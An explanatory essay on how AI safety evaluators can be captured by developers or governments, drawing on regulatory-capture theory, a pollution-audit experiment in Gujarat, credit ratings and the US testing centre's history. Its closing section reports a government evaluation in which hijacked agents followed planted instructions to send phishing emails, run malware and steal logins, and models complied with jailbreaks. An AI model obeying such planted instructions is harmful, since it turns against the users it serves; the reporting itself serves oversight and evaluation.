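# Capture of AI safety evaluators, and who sets the standards they apply

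## What capture means, and how an AI evaluation is commissioned

An AI safety evaluation tests what harm an AI system could do, or how well the company behind it guards against that harm. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as a hostile user would and record what it produces. Another is the benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. Some evaluations focus on a single field, such as virology or computer security, and need specialists to write the tasks and mark the answers.

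Evaluators are the bodies that do this work and report what they find. Some are part of government, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others, such as METR, are non-profits. Commercial firms are also entering the field. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consultancy Accenture has set up an evaluation practice with Anthropic, one of the leading developers (the companies that build the systems under evaluation). The commissioner is whoever orders, funds or allows an evaluation, and may be a government or the developer itself.

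Developers also test their own models, and in some ways they are the best placed to do it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, count expertise and low cost among the advantages of this arrangement. But developers have a conflict of interest. A company that writes, runs and interprets the test of its own product has reasons to make it lenient, especially when a government will act on the result. Developers' claims are also hard for outsiders to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that much of the information needed to judge these claims is confidential, often for good reason, and that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

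This is why there is demand for outside evaluators, but they need access to the developer's model and so far have mostly got it on the developer's terms. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the company largely controls what is assessed, who does the testing, what is published and how people interpret the results, whether it opts in to an external evaluation or commissions and pays for one. A private evaluator that depends on such work also has a conflict of interest, since a harsh report may lose it the next contract. A state institute does not face that pressure and may see classified material that most private testers cannot, but it answers to a government, which may have its own reasons to want a model cleared or condemned.

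### What counts as capture

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulation. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves, and that it is designed and operated primarily for their benefit. They sometimes want money from the state, but more often they want protection from rivals. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. Stigler's main worked case was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened the railways most on short journeys, and he found that states where the railways carried freight over longer distances tended to allow heavier trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never uses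 the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have long identified the article with the idea.

Stigler reasoned backwards, from who gained by a rule to what the rule was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this far too easy. Almost any rule leaves somebody better off, and an industry may gain from one through coincidence, through a mistake, through slow drift inside an agency, or because a rule that serves the public happens to suit the industry as well. In their definition, capture moves regulation consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it ought to show three things:

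- an account of the public interest specific enough to be proved wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the special interest;
- intent and action by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Evidence of motive can't substitute for the last item. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss regard it as evidence only of what one observer with a stake in the matter expected, not of what the commission went on to do. They accept that such a strict standard will miss some real cases, but consider false alarms more common. The standard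 is even harder to meet for AI evaluators, because the decisive act would usually take place in a confidential contract or a private conversation.

Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public still gains something from the regulation, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholesale replacement. Capture can loosen rules as easily as tighten them. The industries Stigler described wanted barriers against competitors, while what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture produces weaker rules and enforcement. An evaluator is more exposed to corrosive capture, which would probably lead to a softer test, a narrower question or a report that comes out too late to matter.

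An evaluator is captured when an interested party, through its own actions, steadily turns the evaluator away from its public purpose and towards that party's aims. In industry capture, the interested party is the companies under evaluation. Carpenter and Moss write mostly about industry but allow that other interests, such as labour unions, can distort regulation too. A government's influence is harder to judge than a union's, because a state institute is supposed to take direction from the government. Political capture is capture by the government of the day for ends other than the evaluator's stated purpose, and the difficulty is establishing what that purpose was. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed. Where an evaluator has no statute, its purpose has to be inferred from its mandate, the written task that sets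 out which risks it may examine and with which powers.

### What capture is easily confused with

Capture is most often confused with dependence. Masakhane, an African research community, designed a benchmark called Uhura and ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts this as only partial independence, because the team could test only what the providers exposed, and only while someone supplied the credits. The team's position would be just as weak if no supplier ever tried to influence a result. Some writers call this kind of dependence capture. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) defines "evaluator capture" as the structural risk that arises when evaluators earn their revenue from the companies they evaluate, and compares it with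 credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took their fees from the issuers they rated. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is only an opportunity for capture. The paper's evidence comes from a simulation whose designers set the strength of early access high enough for an effect to show above random noise, so it illustrates a mechanism but cannot show how common capture is.

An honest error can help a developer just as much. Suppose a team uses clumsy prompts, fails to draw out a skill the model has, and reports that the skill is absent. The developer benefits even though nobody pressured the team.

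A shared outlook is a subtler influence. A team made up largely of former developer staff may treat a certain risk as far-fetched because everyone they ever worked with did. Carpenter and Moss discuss this as cultural capture but, as with other forms of capture, count it only if firms deliberately set out to shape the climate of opinion for private benefit, at the public's expense. Often firms will not have done so, but the evaluator's composition (who its members, staff and leaders are, and where they come from) still determines whose idea of danger goes into the tests, so it is worth examining even where there is no capture.

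A newly elected legislature may pass a law telling a state institute to stop working on one risk and start on another. Critics may think the choice reckless, but voters can see it and reverse it. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation with this kind of electoral approval less likely to meet their definition of capture than a change that starts inside an agency. A minister who leaves the mandate unchanged but privately tells the director to withhold a report is much more likely to meet it.

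### Levers and the two kinds of authority

A commissioner can influence an evaluator through its funding, the appointment and dismissal of its people, its mandate, its access to models and control over publication. A government's budget and choice of director are usually public, but the terms on which a developer gives an evaluator access usually are not. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, under which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

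Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority from infrastructure authority, and the levers can be sorted by which one they affect. Design authority is the power to decide what evaluators test, which measures they use, and what counts as harm or as a pass. It has two levels. Framework authority, the higher level, is the power to set the rules of the evaluation, including the scoring. Content authority is the power to contribute tasks, data or languages within rules that someone else has set. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, money and model access on which the evaluation runs. Mandate and appointment mainly affect design authority, while money and access mainly affect infrastructure authority. Publication affects both, because writing up the findings is part of design and a provider can attach conditions about publishing to the access it grants.

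A body can hold one kind of authority and lack the other. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that those in which African teams designed the test but did not fully control the resources were at most partially independent. Only two projects, a Ugandan speech-recognition study and a South African sentiment benchmark, reached a high level of independence, and in both the local team controlled the design and the infrastructure. Twelve cases are few, and the link between control of resources and independence is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues say, because the paper counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They found a similar division among the national institutes that test models jointly.

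### One test, followed through

In a hypothetical case, a ministry funds a state institute, and a developer agrees to let the institute examine a new language model before release. The concern is whether the model would help a biology novice engineer a harmful pathogen, an example from Thurnherr and colleagues. All the figures below are invented.

The institute's staff start with a risk model, which describes who might attempt such a thing, where they would get stuck and what sort of help would get them further. They settle on an untrained amateur who needs help with planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. The mandate has already shaped the evaluation by this point. If the ministry had limited the institute to studying organised groups with trained scientists, the staff would not have considered the amateur, and the final report could have been entirely accurate without mentioning him.

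Next they design a test to measure the risk. Forty volunteers without biological training each write a plan for a harmless stand-in procedure, twenty with the model's help and twenty with ordinary web search, and specialists mark the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Multiple-choice questions would cost a fraction as much but reveal far less about what a person could do with the answers, so a budget cut can change the test without anyone ordering the change. Appointments matter too, because the ministry chooses the director, the director chooses the specialists, and the specialists decide what a workable plan looks like.

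In the test, twelve of the twenty volunteers with the model produce a workable plan, against six of the twenty without it. The developer had supplied a version with its refusal filters switched off. If it had offered only the public version, which declines most such questions, the result might have been seven instead of twelve. Both results would be accurate, but the public version shows what an ordinary customer would experience, while the unfiltered one shows what happens once somebody gets round the filters or steals the model. Access also depends on time. Kalkar and colleagues mention complaints of very tight deadlines, and a team with four days instead of four weeks may never find the prompts that bring out what the model can do.

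Whether twelve successes against six is dangerous depends on the criterion. If no model may double a novice's rate of success, the model fails. If the model must enable an amateur to carry out the physical work from beginning to end, it passes, because a written plan doesn't show that the amateur could do the work. Whoever held framework authority had therefore done much to decide the verdict before the trial began. The result also leaves room for interpretation, because with groups of twenty, a gap of this size falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A cautious author could call it inconclusive, and an alarmed one could call it a warning. A larger trial would help to settle the matter, but someone would have to pay for it.

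The last step is the report. In biology there is a real reason to withhold parts of it, since a detailed account of what the model got right might itself be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to company boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summarised or redacted ones to everyone else. But a clause that lets the developer strike out a hazardous protocol may also let it strike out the number twelve, or hold the report until two months after the release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers may want notice and review to protect sensitive information, but that overly strict terms delay disclosure or discourage evaluators from speaking up. The minimum it asks for includes full editorial control, meaning that the evaluator decides what its published report says, and no significant payment that depends on the outcome.

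### What people close to AI policy report

Most of the evidence on how often companies use such methods is private, so for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed people who see it happen. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, most of them American. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most at the time.

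| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems, standards and measures policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and computing power that shape what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or releasing the flattering ones |
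| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to the technical and social standing of industry figures |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, jointly hosted events, ties with journalists |

Agenda-setting comes closest to the work of evaluators. One interviewee, a researcher in AI ethics, complained that companies promote convenient measures of harm, such as the demographic diversity of people in generated images, and that these crowd out larger problems. A company that gets its preferred measure adopted gains some design authority over every later test that uses it, without paying or appointing anybody. Unlike Stigler, most interviewees worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

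Most of the interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. Wei and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that it was, and the method would not support that conclusion. Interviews can show that informed people see a channel in use, and can describe how it works from the inside, including details such as dinner invitations. They cannot show how often it works or whether a given decision would have gone differently without it. The sample was not random, so the figure of 15 of 17 cannot be used to estimate how widespread agenda-setting is. A printed list of mechanisms may also have prompted some of the answers. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the interviews are evidence about action by the industry but do not prove a shift in policy. They were also more about policy in general than about evaluators, and took place more than two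 years before Illinois and California legislated on outside evaluators of AI. Testing whether the source of an evaluator's pay changes its findings requires varying the source and comparing the results, as researchers did with pollution auditors in India.

Nobody has published such an experiment on AI evaluators. What there is to go on is mostly contracts, budgets, appointments, mandates and the reports themselves. These can show who was in a position to bend an evaluation, and a finding of capture needs evidence of a shift and of somebody's act on top of that. The same questions apply to every case:

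- Who pays the evaluator, and can the payer withdraw the money after an unwelcome result?
- Who appoints its leaders and staff, and who can dismiss them?
- Who writes the criteria, including the choice of risks and the mark that counts as a pass?
- Who grants access to the model, in which version and for how long?
- Who can stop, delay or edit what the evaluator publishes?

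## An experiment in India on who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, went to court because the government was letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting factories, in addition to existing inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Private auditors did much of this work, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution from the plant's pipes and chimneys, and sent the figures to the board.

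The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years running, its teams needed a fresh certificate every two years, and the board could strike off anyone who filed false figures. These rules didn't help much. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the figures unreliable. Plants that disclosed what they paid for an audit reported an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

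### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was the 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that had to hire private auditors. A lottery placed 233 of them under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

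- The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use the one it got.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool that the researchers had raised. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
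- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old rules without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what the colleges found.

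Auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, the dust in boiler smoke. The rechecks found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the rechecks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the share of readings that showed compliance was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the rechecks.

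Readings can also cluster below a limit because plants clean up just enough to comply, or because a captured regulator set the limit where plants could barely meet it. Duflo and colleagues rejected both explanations because the rechecks would then have clustered in the same place.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some remained, as auditors still put 39% of the treated plants in the band just below the dust limit, while the rechecks put 14% there. The improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and such firms reported differently depending on who had hired them. Within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules.

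About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was also lower in the treated group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few very dirty plants in the untreated group account for part of the average difference, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

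The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the cuts in pollution came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where pollution was over the limit by a factor of less than one and a half. More truthful auditing reduced pollution where a regulator was likely to act on the result.

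### Which part did the work

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, from the central pool and its higher fee, or from the rechecks, because the treated plants got the new rules as a package. Duflo and colleagues say the sample was too small to test the parts one by one.

Pay for accuracy is a partial exception, since it began a year later. Reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started, which suggests that it had an effect of its own. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that season might explain the rise.

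They also argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If nobody checks their work, auditors can take a higher fee and still invent figures. Rechecks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. The argument is plausible, but the data don't test it.

Gujarat adopted only some of the package. The board's leadership approved the reform in 2012, and it took effect in January 2015, after the court agreed. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose, and plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, found in 2019 that the board had still not introduced on-site rechecks. Instead, its officials read through the reports themselves. None of them gave a reason, though 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of the existing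 auditors.

Government auditors later checked the environmental audits of 26 industrial units in Gujarat for 2017 to 2019. They describe the results in *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution in the state. They found mismatches between the audit data and the board's own inspection reports, and noted that the public could not see the audits. The 26 units included refineries and power stations, unlike the small mills in the experiment, and the inspectors did not compare their results with the years before 2015. The findings therefore don't prove that the reform failed, but they give no reason to think that random assignment and a set fee are enough without rechecks.

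The idea has not spread far within India. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied Gujarat's scheme but changed nothing. National rules followed in 2025. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that they let firms hire their own auditors, although regulators can also assign auditors. The rules forbid other financial ties between auditor and client, but they do not address the conflict created by the audit fee itself, and they leave payment to any guidelines the central government may issue.

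### What honesty costs an auditor

A calculation with invented figures shows why the old safeguards were so weak. An auditor earns 100 a year from a client and expects to keep the client indefinitely if nothing goes wrong. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the auditor values each year's fee at 0.9 times the previous year's. The future fees are then worth 100 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 900.

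If an adverse report loses the client half the time, an honest auditor who finds a violation can expect to lose half of 900, or 450. A false report avoids that loss but carries a 5% chance of detection. Honesty is more profitable only if 5% of the penalty exceeds 450, so the penalty must be more than 9,000, or ninety years of fees from this client. Few regulators would impose a penalty that large, and few small firms could pay it.

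If more checking raises the chance of detection to 20%, as with the readings that the colleges repeated, the necessary penalty falls to 2,250. Random assignment reduces the auditor's gain from a false report from 450 to zero, because a lottery decides who audits the plant next year, whatever this year's report says.

The auditor may still invent the numbers to avoid measuring. If the measurements cost 40 out of the fee of 100, inventing the numbers saves the auditor 40. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed 800 if the chance of detection is 5%, or 200 if it is 20%. If the plant also pays a bribe of 60, the auditor gains 100 from a false report, and the penalty has to exceed 2,000 or 500 at those same chances of detection.

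A regulator can reach the lower figure by striking the auditor off. An honest auditor who keeps 60 a year after costs has future profits worth 540, so a 20% risk of losing them costs 108, slightly more than the false report brings in. A 5% risk costs only 27, which doesn't outweigh the savings from skipping the measurements. The lottery therefore makes an ordinary penalty sufficient, provided someone does the rechecks.

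### Bonds whose sellers paid for the rating

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the issuer selling a bond usually paid for its rating. An issuer could show a planned bond to several rating agencies, learn roughly what rating each would give, and hire the most generous one. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, warns that AI audits could repeat this mistake.

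Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of the agencies, both from 2011. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts. The agency's internal surveillance team made more accurate judgments than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study assigned payment at random, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but the pattern is what the calculation would predict.

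The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends having issuers pay for ratings. It argues that this model gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, including payment by investors and government-sponsored ratings. It also points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is good evidence that the ratings had some value, but it doesn't settle whether they were too high, because an agency can inflate every grade and still rank the bonds correctly. Inflated grades matter to buyers who can hold only top-rated bonds, because they rely on the grade itself.

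The reforms did not change the basic arrangement. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the agencies under which issuers had to pay for ratings upfront. An agency no longer had to please the issuer to collect this year's fee of 100, but next year's business still depended on the issuer, and so did most of the 900. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, restricted the other services an agency could sell to companies it rated. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

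### Pooling the money for AI assessments

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to watching what they say in the hope that companies will work with them again. Her account is second-hand and names no one, but it describes the same worry that lay behind the Indian experiment. An AI evaluator can also lose access to the model, which may matter more than losing a fee. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it still needs developers to give it access.

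In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie (2025) propose that the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, so that no company would choose or directly pay its own. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is roughly $10 million to $50 million a year on the paper's spending figures of $19 billion to $100 billion. Philanthropists could add to the fund. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and would set the conditions for becoming an assessor, such as red-teaming experience and good security. Assessors would rotate after a set period with one company and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

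Siegel-Singh also favours a pool, funded by governments as well as companies. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea, but does not detail what Anthropic would accept. The question of funding has become more pressing since Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists funding among the questions those promises left open.

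Koivula and Tlaie's plan would pay assessors from a central pool, as in Gujarat, but the fund would choose them instead of assigning them by lottery. The plan also relies on the companies' consent, whereas Gujarat's plants had to accept the auditor assigned to them, and the board could shut down a plant that filed no audit. Even so, about three in ten plants in the experiment filed nothing in a given year. A developer that can refuse the assigned evaluator, or give it a poor version of the model, still has power over the evaluator, no matter who pays the fee.

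A lottery also needs enough evaluators to draw from. The Gujarat experiment began with 42 audit firms, all certified to do the same job, whereas AI evaluators are few and specialised. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations in the public reports that developers issue with their models, and found that the developers had done 68% of them in-house. The outside evaluators were a small group who worked repeatedly with different companies, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate. If only two teams can judge whether a model would help somebody to make a pathogen, choosing between them at random doesn't achieve much.

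Scarcity also weakens the penalties, because a fund with only three evaluators might hesitate to strike one off in the way a regulator with forty auditors can. The same small group would also do the rechecking, whereas the colleges that rechecked Gujarat's readings never audited those plants themselves. Longer assignments may make sense, because a team needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year for such complex work, though longer terms let the auditor and the client get closer. A lottery also doesn't address the risk that an evaluator hopes to work for the developer one day, which Koivula and Tlaie also raise.

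The recheck is the hardest part of the experiment to copy for AI. Two teams with the same equipment can measure the dust in the same chimney and expect similar numbers, and the law limits the amount of dust. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. As in the pathogen trial, the result depends on the test conditions, so two competent teams can disagree without either having cheated. If evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with a second team, they would learn to choose the tests everybody else runs, which would be poor at finding a danger nobody had thought of.

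A second team could still rerun the same test on the same version of the model, or check the logs to see whether the evaluator had done what its report described. This would catch invented results, which were the main problem in Gujarat, but not an evaluator who had honestly run a test that was too easy. Letting several groups design their own tests with equal access would help with that. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked developers for something similar in a letter in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

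In the experiment, the researchers ran the pool. They held the money, assigned auditors by lot, and had no stake in whether a mill passed. But Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the first money and bring in the founding members. The non-profit running the pool would decide who counts as a qualified assessor and which methods are acceptable, so it would have much of the control over how every assessment it paid for was designed.

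The fund would also depend on income from companies that could leave. If four companies contributed equally and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a quarter of that income. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but it would give a government a say in the fund, and perhaps in who ran it. Choosing assessors by lot would limit any administrator's power, though somebody would still have to decide who was eligible. The administrator could also neglect the rechecks, as Gujarat's board did, unless the fund's rules made them compulsory and somebody outside the fund could enforce them.

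## The United States: a testing centre under changing political direction

The United States has had a public evaluator of AI since 2023. No developer pays it or appoints its director, but it answers to the president. Across two administrations, it began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since the autumn of 2026. It has always been a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes measurement standards and technical guidance, most of which are voluntary for companies.

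### One office, three names

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after the president signed an executive order on AI. The institute's staff were to test advanced models for dangers to national security and public safety, and to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination and privacy. No law created the institute, and companies took part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before and after release, and by the end of that year the institute and its British counterpart had jointly published results on a model from each company.

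Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived, but in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it. He complained that national security had become a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he narrowed the office's work on American models to demonstrable risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The office no longer covered discrimination, privacy or the labelling of AI content. Lutnick added the study of foreign AI, including its capabilities, whether it contains backdoors and whether it spreads a foreign government's influence. He also wanted the centre to represent American interests against foreign rules he considered burdensome. In July 2025 the White House added a political criterion in its AI Action Plan, asking the centre to study how closely Chinese models followed the Communist Party's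 talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate.

The centre's third name came from a change in official vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order on the term "super intelligence", which he wanted officials to use instead of "artificial intelligence". RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an article on a conservative site, quotes the order's opening argument that current systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined the older term. By the next day NIST had edited its AI page, which dates from 2017 and now appears as NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). There is no public sign that the new name changed which risks the centre examines.

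The centre's funding has hardly changed. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in its first full year, and the centre still gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's November 2026 article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Britain's institute has six to eight times as much, depending on the account. Specialists and computing time are expensive, so the centre's budget limits the tests it can run alone and makes industry partners more useful.

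### What industry supplies

The Biden administration gave industry a formal role in the institute's work from the start. In February 2024 it launched a consortium of more than 200 organisations to help the institute develop guidance and test methods. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta joined, alongside universities and advocacy groups. Members had no vote on the institute's findings, but they could contribute to the methods used to reach them. This gave the developers some of the authority over what the tests of their own products contained.

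The government could also use the consortium to steer its members. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent them a new research agreement. The agreement no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills expected of members, and it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The new administration renamed the institute three months later.

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing services, has a closer relationship with the centre. In February 2025 the institute chose Scale as its first outside evaluator. The two work under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract that lets a federal laboratory and a private partner do research together. Four months later Meta, whose advanced models Scale might have to test, paid about $14 billion for 49% of the company, reportedly without voting rights. Meta also hired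 Scale's chief executive to lead its AI work.

The partnership produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. It consists of 600 questions on chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis that works equally well for a medicine and a poison. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts curated the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 advanced models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Scale's researchers did not find that models became more reluctant to answer as the risk rose and the benefit fell. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

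Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject. He thinks the government must analyse the results and make any policy decisions. Scale contributed the capacity to build the test, and so did much to determine how to measure the risk. That is a reasonable division of labour for an office with $10 million, but it gives Scale influence over what counts as a dangerous answer in chemistry. Scale also has a commercial interest in such work, and Fenkell said it could build similar tests in any field the government cares about.

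Meta's stake in Scale creates a more specific problem. Scale keeps the DualChem questions private because a model that has seen a test in training can score well without having the ability it measures. If the questions reached Meta's training teams, Meta's models could gain an advantage that no other developer had. There is no evidence that this has happened, or that Meta has tried to influence Scale's work for the government. But the test's value depends on a barrier between the two companies that outsiders can't inspect.

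### Directors who did not stay

Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House adviser, ran the institute for its first year and left in February 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, to lead it, but the White House forced him out after four days. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, cites a Washington Post report that officials acted once they realised where he had worked.

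The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Some officials thought Burns's removal stemmed from that dispute, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

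Concern about a conflict of interest would be a better justification for the decision. The director of a testing centre oversees judgments about Anthropic's models and those of its competitors, and a recent employee might favour his old company or simply share its view of which dangers matter. But the government could have addressed this by requiring him to stay out of decisions on Anthropic, or raised it before appointing him, since his employment history was public. The White House also did not remove everyone with a background at a developer. In July 2026 the centre's head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A general rule against industry ties would have affected him too, so the reported objection looks more like one to Anthropic in particular. However, the accounts of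 motive are anonymous or second-hand, and the White House has not published its reasons.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research. He resigned in July after three months, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

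Whatever the reasons for these departures, the next director of the American centre can see that the post has no fixed term and can be lost within days. Auditors in Gujarat faced a comparable risk, since one who reported honestly could lose the plant's future business. Technical staff can keep testing without a permanent head, as they did through the summer, but they then have nobody whose main job is to argue for releasing their results.

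### Reports on Chinese models

The centre's best-known reports under its second name concern models from Chinese companies. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing several DeepSeek models with American ones. Much of it dealt with ordinary security questions, including hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

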